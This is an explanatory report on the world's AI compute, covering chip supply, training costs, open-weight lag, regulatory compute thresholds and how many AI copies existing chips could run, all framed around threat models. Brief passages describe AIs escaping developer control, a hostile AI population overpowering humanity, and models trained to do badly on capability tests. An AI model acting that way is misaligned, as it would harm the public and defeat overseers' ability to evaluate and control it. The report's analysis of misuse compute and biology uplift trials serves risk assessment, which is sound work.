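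Even 2.5-fold growth a year may be hard to sustain. Chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year to make up the rest. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70 per cent a year. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Three more years of 1.9-fold growth would take it to about $7 trillion. The latest sales figures show some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

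### Owners and users

The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that use them to build frontier models. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, and Meta owned about 2.3 million. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and both companies use many chips to choose which ads and posts people see. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

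OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100e then running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) followed in September with estimates for five developers, including xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI:

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
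| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38 per cent of those in operation. Smaller developers, cloud customers and recommendation systems probably account for much of the rest.

The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips matches Nvidia's sales in the years it added them, and calculates how many of those chips 1.9 gigawatts could run. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental price of a chip, which gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate. The same check for the end of 2024 agreed less well, with 506,000 H100e against 384,000.

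The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which are Amazon's. But the size of the gap in capacity between the two companies remains uncertain.

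Figures for how much hardware each company uses also go out of date quickly, because companies can rent chips to each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e. That is roughly half of what xAI had been using a few months earlier.

Use of AI compute is likely to become more concentrated. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent within five. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80 per cent in about three years. They could not keep quadrupling for long after that, because there would be few chips left to take over. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in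 the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

For threat models, this means that few companies can train a frontier model, so regulators have few companies to watch. It also means that if one company's model has a hidden fault, that model could be running on a large fraction of the world's chips.

### Research, training and serving customers

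How a developer divides its compute affects how fast it can improve its models, and R&D compute may account for part of the recent acceleration in AI progress. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D, including training, and serving users. In 2024, R&D used more than half, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Anthropic spent a larger share on R&D. Of the roughly $6.8 billion it spent on cloud computing in 2025, $4.1 billion went to training its models, according to reporting by The Information that Epoch AI uses. That suggests roughly 60 per cent went to research and training and 40 per cent to serving customers.

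In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that in one week in July, about 6 per cent of its R&D compute went to safety work and about 12 per cent to R&D led by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If R&D still took 60 per cent of Anthropic's total compute, safety work would have used less than 4 per cent of the total.

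These figures are a company's own estimates for a single week. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that developers regularly report how much compute goes to AI R&D, to safety research and to outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any agreement to slow AI development would need these audited reports, even one that only delayed a company's internal use of new models, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

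Anthropic similarly calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage that Wheatley (2026) quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The number of chips is easier to verify than their use. A data centre is visible from above, but a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon, so an auditor would need access to records of the work to check what the chips were used for.

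### What limits supply

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply the data. Manufacturers join the two in a process called advanced packaging. The finished chip then needs a place in a data centre with enough electricity. The scarcest of these inputs limits how much computing capacity the world can add.

Somala found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the scarcest inputs to AI chip production in 2025. Logic dies were not a bottleneck, so more fabrication plants for them would have added few chips that year.

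The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it is growing only 3.4-fold, though the demand figure is very uncertain. Both suggest a shortage of working chips, but neither shows whether the cause is too little chip production or a lack of power and buildings.

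One company's experience suggests that chip production, more than electricity, limits the supply of AI computing power. If electricity were the main limit, finished chips would pile up in warehouses. At CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, the time from delivery to use instead fell from about three months to a matter of weeks during 2025, though this evidence is now a year old. Production can also expand quickly for a single buyer. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that the number of TPUs, Google's AI chips, shipped rose by about 65 per cent from the second to the third quarter of 2026, and that their total computing power doubled. Google may have obtained packaging or memory that other chip makers would have used, in which case world supply grew by less.

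Power could become a tighter limit than memory or packaging. At OpenAI's ratio of capacity to electricity, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would need about 22 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares AI's total consumption with that of New York state. Finance may also become a tighter limit. In June 2026, five of the largest buyers of data-centre equipment were on course, by the third quarter, to invest more than their businesses brought in, which would leave them dependent on borrowing or savings. Memory and packaging are the best-supported candidates for the tightest limit in 2025 and a reasonable guess for 2026, while power and money are more likely to matter in a forecast that runs to 2029.

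### The gap between the United States and China

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI derived these shares from customs records and data on domestic production. The shares are based on where chips are located, so China's share excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Customs records are also unreliable for tracking smuggled chips.

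American export controls explain part of the gap. When the United States restricted sales of its fastest chips in 2022, Nvidia designed compliant versions for China. One of them, the H800, had slower connections between chips but the same rated speed as an H100. The United States banned it in October 2023. Its successor, the H20, had about 15 per cent of an H100's rated speed, and the United States banned it in April 2025. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100e. This figure understates their usefulness, because the H20 kept its fast memory and runs trained models better than its rated speed suggests.

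Epoch AI's sales data and its separate estimate of smuggling allow a rough account of where China's compute came from:

| Source, 2022–2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Legal sales of Nvidia chips designed for China | about 380,000 |
| Huawei's chips, 2024–2025 | about 710,000 |
| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 |

Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the total to 1.75 million H100e, about 9 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide. This total excludes chips from smaller Chinese makers and chips that arrived before the controls. Smuggling probably brought in more compute than legal sales did, although the low end of the smuggling estimate is below the legal figure. The controls still had a large effect, because even 1.6 million smuggled H100e would be only 8 per cent of world sales.

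The policy could change these figures quickly. In the notes to its sales data, Epoch AI expected Nvidia to sell the H200 in China in 2026. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so each one adds nearly as much compute as seven H20s.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a report by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100e, Horinger has about 100,000, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the world's largest data centre in September 2024. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since then, so a 14-fold gap corresponds to about 27 months of growth.

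### Could a shortage of chips hold back a rival or secret project?

A country's share of AI chips is a poor measure of what one project there could have. Ten per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 is 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI was using. If the Chinese government had put all of them into a single project, it could have matched any one American developer in raw capacity. But it would have had to take the chips from the companies already using them and combine different chip models spread over many sites, which is slow and inefficient for training. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to collect if many small buyers hold them. The United States could also pool its chips, and it would have seven times as many.

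A fixed compute threshold is much easier to reach than parity with a rival. A site with 100,000 H100e, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would take about two weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's SB 53 applies. No plausible export control would stop a state from training a model of that size. But the state would lack the compute to train a model as large as its rival's in the same time while also running experiments and serving users.

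Software progress also lowers a compute threshold every year. Suppose that a step in a threat model needs as much compute as Colossus 2 can supply, that a project has one-fourteenth of that compute, and that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. With no new chips, the project could take the step after about two years and five months. If its hardware also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need about 16 months. In threat models where a single AI model with a certain ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, chip controls therefore do little more than delay that model's development.

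If the danger instead comes from one side overpowering the other, the controls keep their value as long as the ratio of chips between the two sides lasts. When both have the same software, a state with a seventh of the chips can run about a seventh as many copies of a model, however efficient the software becomes.

So far, Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than their hardware would suggest. In October 2026, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That lag is far shorter than Horinger's 27 months, though this compares test scores in one field with the size of one building. The lag may be short because Z.ai rents better hardware abroad, uses its compute more efficiently, or learns from published methods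 and the outputs of stronger models. If Chinese developers depend mainly on what American companies reveal, the gap would widen once those companies kept their best models and methods to themselves, and the shortage of chips would then matter more.

The need for secrecy also limits a project's size, because large sites use a lot of power. A site with 100,000 H100e of Huawei's 910C would need about 130,000 chips at 700 watts each. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the site would need about 180 megawatts. Analysts already find sites of that size in satellite images. But a secret project inside a known company would not need a new site. Five per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 is 87,000 H100e, nearly as much as at Horinger, and from outside the project would look like any other research. Software progress also makes separate sites harder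 to find. If the compute required falls threefold a year, a project that needs 180 megawatts today would need about 20 in two years.

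## What does a dangerous model cost, and who could pay for it?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model Our World in Data lists, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Few companies could have paid to develop it. Many more could afford to train a model as good as the best of a few years ago, and almost anyone can pay to use one. A threat model therefore has to specify whether the actor needs a new capability or an existing one.

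### What a frontier training run costs

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so analysts estimate it from the amount of computation used. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* takes its compute figures from Epoch AI, which uses the developer's figure when there is one. Otherwise, Epoch AI calculates the compute from the hours the chips ran or from the number of updates made to the model during training. To convert compute into money, analysts count a share of the chips' cost, based on how much of their working life the run used, and add the cost of electricity.

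Here is a rough version for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. If the site lasts five years, that comes to $8.5 billion a year. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to electricity, the site would hold about 916,000 H100e, so each H100e would cost about $1.06 an hour. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed:

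9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) ≈ 330 million chip-hours  
330 million chip-hours × $1.06 ≈ $350 million

Training would cost about $700 million if the hardware ran at 20 per cent of its rated speed, which is plausible if much of the training used a slower, more precise number format. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, also puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

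Neither figure covers staff, failed runs or the experiments before a final run. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the full development cost, staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy the rest. Experiments have since become a much larger expense. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to You. A single run of GPT-6 Astra's size now costs about that much, and Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Many large companies and most governments could raise $700 million for a run, but very few could also pay for the research needed to know how to use that money.

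Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training frontier language models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and the compute used to train them fivefold. Compute has grown faster than cost because a dollar spent on chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for growth in compute is four- to sixfold a year, which compounds to between 64- and 216-fold over three years.

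The largest known runs have grown more slowly than this. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra took less than twice as much fourteen months later, or about 1.7-fold growth a year. Poleg's chart shows the cost of the most expensive run rising about tenfold since GPT-4, or roughly twofold a year. Missing data may explain part of the difference, because about half of the 1,102 models Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Developers may also have moved compute from final runs to experiments and serving customers. If a threat model needs a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, that run would come about 18 months after GPT-6 Astra at fivefold annual growth and more than four years after it at 1.7-fold.

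In 2024 Epoch AI found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 3.1), and forecast that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. That forecast has held up fairly well. Starting from $350 million to $700 million in September 2026, the cost would pass $1 billion during 2027 if it grew 3.5-fold a year, and by early 2028 if it doubled each year.

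### The falling price of a fixed capability

While the best models become more expensive to train, any given level of ability becomes cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

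The price in that example fell much faster than the average rate, which would have given a drop of about 45-fold. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, they fall 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors offer it too.

Other methods give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill, fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, while the cost of solving problems from one mathematics competition fell only 3.23-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, with quality held constant, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning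 models used enough extra tokens per task to outweigh the lower price per token. Zhu's index also depends heavily on how quality is measured. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the result by 0.49 log points a year.

Part of the disagreement is probably because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. Roodman and Bye's approach better fits an attacker who is free to pick the cheapest model. For long, open-ended work, though, the cost of a completed task is the better guide, and it may not be falling.

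To see how much the rate matters, suppose that some use of AI costs $100 million today. The time until it costs $1 million is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

At 13-fold a year, a 100-fold fall takes about 1.8 years (log 100 ÷ log 13, or 2 ÷ 1.114). At a third of that rate on a log scale, or about 2.35-fold a year (the cube root of 13), the same fall takes about 5.4 years.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | From $100 million to $1 million |
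|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye's average | 1.8 years |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is first reached | 3.0 years |
| 2.35-fold | A third of 13-fold on a log scale | 5.4 years |
| 2.1-fold | Zhu's index at constant quality | 6.3 years |

None of these rates measures how fast training gets cheaper. The price per question covers running a model that has already been trained. That price can fall because the seller accepts a lower profit or serves the model more efficiently, and neither helps anyone else train one. One reader objected to Roodman and Bye that it may also fall because investors are covering the seller's losses. Developers also train small models on the outputs of large ones, so the small model is cheap to run only because somebody has already paid for the large one.

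The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability depends on chips and methods. If chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year and better methods cut the compute required to a third each year, as assumed earlier for secret projects, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year. A $100 million training run would then cost $1 million after about three years. If a threat model applied the 13-fold rate to training, its date for new actors building their own models would be more than a year too early.

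### When cheaper AI helps defenders

Cheaper AI benefits the leading developers as well as the actors behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which each actor gets better performance from the same budget. The performance effect lets the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first.

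Suppose, with invented budgets, that a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower spends $10 million, and efficiency improves 4.5-fold a year. The follower matches the leader's present model after log(100) ÷ log(4.5), or about three years. By then the leader's $1 billion buys a hundred times as much effective compute as before, so the leader still has a hundredfold advantage. If the leader also raises its budget, the gap widens, but the follower still reaches today's capability in about three years.

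Those three years help defenders only if the leader tests its model, notices the dangerous capability and tells the people who can prepare for it. A stronger model also has to be useful against an attacker with a weaker one. This is plausible for software flaws, because a defender with a better model can search for them first, although the software's owners still have to install the repairs before the follower catches up. It is less plausible for biology, because designing a biological weapon may be much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a population, as Puri (2026) points out in *Small models, big threats*. A better model would not protect people in time if making and distributing the vaccine took longer than the lead lasted.

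Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in cyber incidents since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary cybercrime in the first few months. But the survey could not detect preparation for a rare, very large attack, and the period was too short for open-weight models to match Fable 5 and spread widely.

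### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who can download a capable model does not need to train one, so in practice defenders have only the time between a capability's first appearance and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months for cyber tasks, so the estimates range from three to seven months.

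These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI. The estimates also compare open-weight models with closed models already on the market. If a developer keeps a stronger model to itself for several months before releasing it, society has longer to prepare than the estimates suggest, provided the developer uses those months to prepare.

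Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home because they need several data-centre chips. According to Epoch AI, the best open model that fits on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less in 2025. For an attacker with only a good gaming computer, a lag of a year is therefore a better assumption than three months.

Followers catch up faster than one would expect from their budgets. In the leader-follower calculation, a follower three to seven months behind has a budget only 1.5 to 2.4 times smaller than the leader's. Yet China's six leading AI firms, which include several of the main publishers of open-weight models, together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue is an imperfect guide to training budgets, but the difference is large enough to suggest that followers save a good deal by copying. A misuse model that assumes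 the attacker, or even the publisher of the open model, must pay the full cost of frontier research will overestimate how long a capability stays exclusive.

### Attacks that need little hardware

Some harmful uses of AI do not require a model close to the frontier. Puri, of the research organisation RAND, collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and tracked how large a model had to be to exceed a given average score on six tests. For a score of 35 per cent, the required size fell about tenfold in a year. The highest score in the data was only 52 per cent, and the data probably end in the first half of 2025, so today's small models are likely to be considerably better.

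Puri then estimated the hardware needed for several kinds of campaign, including disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri based the scale of each simulation on a real case and added up the computation needed for all the text, images and audio. Puri measured that computation on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Every campaign's upper estimate was below ten V100s, which a buyer could get second-hand for several thousand dollars. Export controls did not cover the V100 or the Apple desktop chip that Puri used for comparison.

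Hardware is therefore no obstacle to such campaigns, but this does not show that they would succeed. Puri assumes models of fewer than 30 billion parameters and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved they are good enough. The campaigns also involve fraud and propaganda, which fall far short of the millions of deaths that Chin's definition of catastrophe requires.

Puri also measured ordinary work, such as protein research and training a recommendation system, and found that it took more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. A single academic experiment used enough computation to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Any compute limit strict enough to prevent the campaigns would also prevent this work.

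### A trial of cheap advice in the laboratory

Puri suggests that an attacker might need very little compute to design a pathogen that could cause catastrophic harm. But the attacker would need more than a design, and the rest may be harder to obtain. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with practical laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal experience a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks and set them five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 had ordinary internet access, and 77 also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

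The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference is not statistically significant. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 per cent and 12 per cent.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. Pooling the results across tasks, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold improvement but weak evidence against a twofold one. Participants with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates than those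 without it on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on work at a computer, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The contrast makes sense, because a model can supply a missing fact more easily than manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

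It is unclear how far the result applies to the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Bad advice was one obstacle for participants. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. Manual skill depends less on the quality of the text, although better demonstrations could help there too. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

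The trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Free AI advice can save only the part of an attack's cost that would have gone to advice. For example, if expert advice makes up a fifth of a project's cost and AI replaces all of it for free, the other four-fifths remain. If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, the AI part of the cost soon becomes negligible, and further price falls hardly change the total.

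### Training-compute thresholds as a measure of danger

Lawmakers nonetheless use training compute to decide which models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Under the assumptions used for GPT-6 Astra, the computing for a training run costs about $4 million to $7 million at the European threshold and about $37 million to $74 million at the Californian one. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is 94 times the European threshold and about 9 times the Californian one.

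Such thresholds are attractive because they are practical. Sastry and colleagues explain that large amounts of compute are easy to detect and count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to share and hard to control. Before a training run starts, there is no model to test, but the developer already knows roughly how much compute the run will take. The biggest spenders also usually reach new capabilities first, so a high threshold identifies the developers most likely to produce a new danger.

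Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and it gets worse with time. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, models below both thresholds will be able to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in a little over two years. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs can have abilities that its own training compute does not reflect. Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools, neither of which adds to its training compute. All the models in Puri's campaigns were below the European threshold.

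Regulators could revise the threshold regularly, but they would have to raise it to keep singling out the frontier and lower it to keep covering every model with the abilities of a 2026 frontier model. The largest training runs grow between 1.7-fold and fivefold a year, and a threshold meant to single out the frontier would have to rise as fast. One meant to cover every model with those 2026 abilities would have to fall to about a third of its value each year, and would soon apply to thousands of harmless models. A rising threshold is a reasonable way to decide which new models to examine first. For capabilities already known to be dangerous, regulators would have to test the models directly, which is more expensive, and Puri notes that developers could cheat by training a model to do badly on the test.

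## How many AI workers could the world's chips run?

A developer that has trained a model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had concentrated on AIs far more capable than any human. Karnofsky imagined hundreds of millions of AIs working against us, each able to do only what a person working remotely can do. He argued that a hostile population of that size would be alarming even if it lived on another planet and could reach us only through the internet.

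Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on each chip. *Counting AGIs* compares a similar number with the 135 million Americans in full-time work. A hundred million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling that workforce, while a small number would change the world little.

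### Where the hundreds of millions came from

Karnofsky took the figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain as a guide to how much compute a human-level system would need. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train the system and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run it:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The calculation assumes a tenth of Cotra's central estimate for the compute to run each copy, and ten times the training compute that the report expected to be available in 2036. Using the central figures for both reduces the count a hundredfold, to about 3 million copies. Karnofsky replies that Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed for training is higher still, so using central estimates consistently would give more copies at a later date.

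The count depends on the ratio of training compute to running compute, and today's training runs are much smaller than 10³⁰ FLOP. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run one copy, the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra would run about 300,000 copies for a year. But a developer's chips can now supply far more compute in a year than a single training run uses. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform Astra's training computation in about eight days, and could run about 14 million copies for a year.

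This also answers an early objection to Karnofsky, that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the model. If the model leaked or escaped its developer's control, the number of copies that could run would depend on how many of the world's chips its new users, or the model itself, could get.

### The worker formula

A more direct estimate starts from the chips. A language model produces text one token at a time, so the number of AI workers is the number of operations available each second divided by the number that each worker uses:

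workers = (chips × operations per second × utilisation) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per worker)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that goes into producing output. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for any one token, so they need less computation per token than models of the same size that use all of them.

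One million H100e at 10 per cent utilisation would perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters, writing 10 tokens a second, uses 2 × 10¹² operations per second, so the chips could run 100 million workers. A model with a trillion active parameters, writing 100 tokens a second, uses a hundred times as many operations, so the same chips could run one million.

Better inputs exist for at least one model. Epoch AI modelled the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion per token, and assumed that users want at least 35 tokens a second. With those values and 10 per cent utilisation, a million H100e could run about 89 million copies. The utilisation figure is still a guess, and the number of copies is very sensitive to it.

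### Why rated speed misleads

A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input, processing many tokens at once, which mostly uses the chips' arithmetic units. It then writes the answer token by token. For each new token, the chips must fetch from memory the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for everything the model has read so far. The arithmetic units often sit idle in this stage while they wait for data.

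In Epoch AI's example, Kimi K2.6 runs on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. Its parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and fetching them once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. One fetch can serve many users, because the rack can produce a token for each of them at the same time. Each user has a different cache, so the caches can't be shared this way. A cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for a text of 8,500 tokens and grows in proportion to the text's length. At around 128,000 tokens each, roughly 120 users' caches take up as much space as the parameters.

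Communication between chips slows the work further. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, the chips reached 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. The memory figure includes time lost moving data between chips.

Epoch AI then estimated what all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce. They made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, or roughly 8 million H100e. Dividing the output by 35 tokens a second gives the number of copies that could run at once, and comparing it with the worker formula gives the utilisation that the formula should have used:

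| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second | Utilisation implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 570 million | 8% |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 170 million | 2.4% |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 14 million | 0.2% |

A guess of 10 per cent is nearly right for short requests, but for long ones it gives fifty times too many copies. The lower rows are the relevant ones for threat models, because an AI that runs a company or plans an attack has to keep a lot of material in context.

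The bottom row may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI assumed that each request starts from scratch, but an agent in the middle of a task can keep its cache between steps instead of rereading everything. This saves arithmetic but takes up memory until the task ends. SemiAnalysis, which ran the tests that Epoch AI used, has since added traffic from coding agents to its benchmark, and Artificial Analysis now measures how many coding agents a system can support per megawatt. Tests like these should eventually provide a better figure than either the formula or the table.

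Kimi K2.6 is also smaller than the best closed models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, and guesses that half of OpenAI's price was profit while Kimi's price was close to the cost of running it. If so, the same chips could run only about a quarter as many copies of GPT-5.5 as of Kimi K2.6.

### The inference index

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li applied an index of arithmetic, memory and communication, introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), to chip sales. Each unit of rated compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, not counting any improvement in the models.

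Over three years, growth of 4.6-fold a year would multiply the number of agents by 97, and growth of 2.6-fold a year would multiply it by 18. For forecasts of more than a year or two, 4.6-fold is better treated as a high estimate than as the trend. It is based on a single year, and part of that year's jump may come from a change of chip generation that will not recur every year. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the capacity to run a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year for both short and long requests. Memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but once chips have enough fast memory, their arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Epoch AI has since revised its estimate of hardware growth downward.

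### Other counts of digital workers

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The 90 per cent interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

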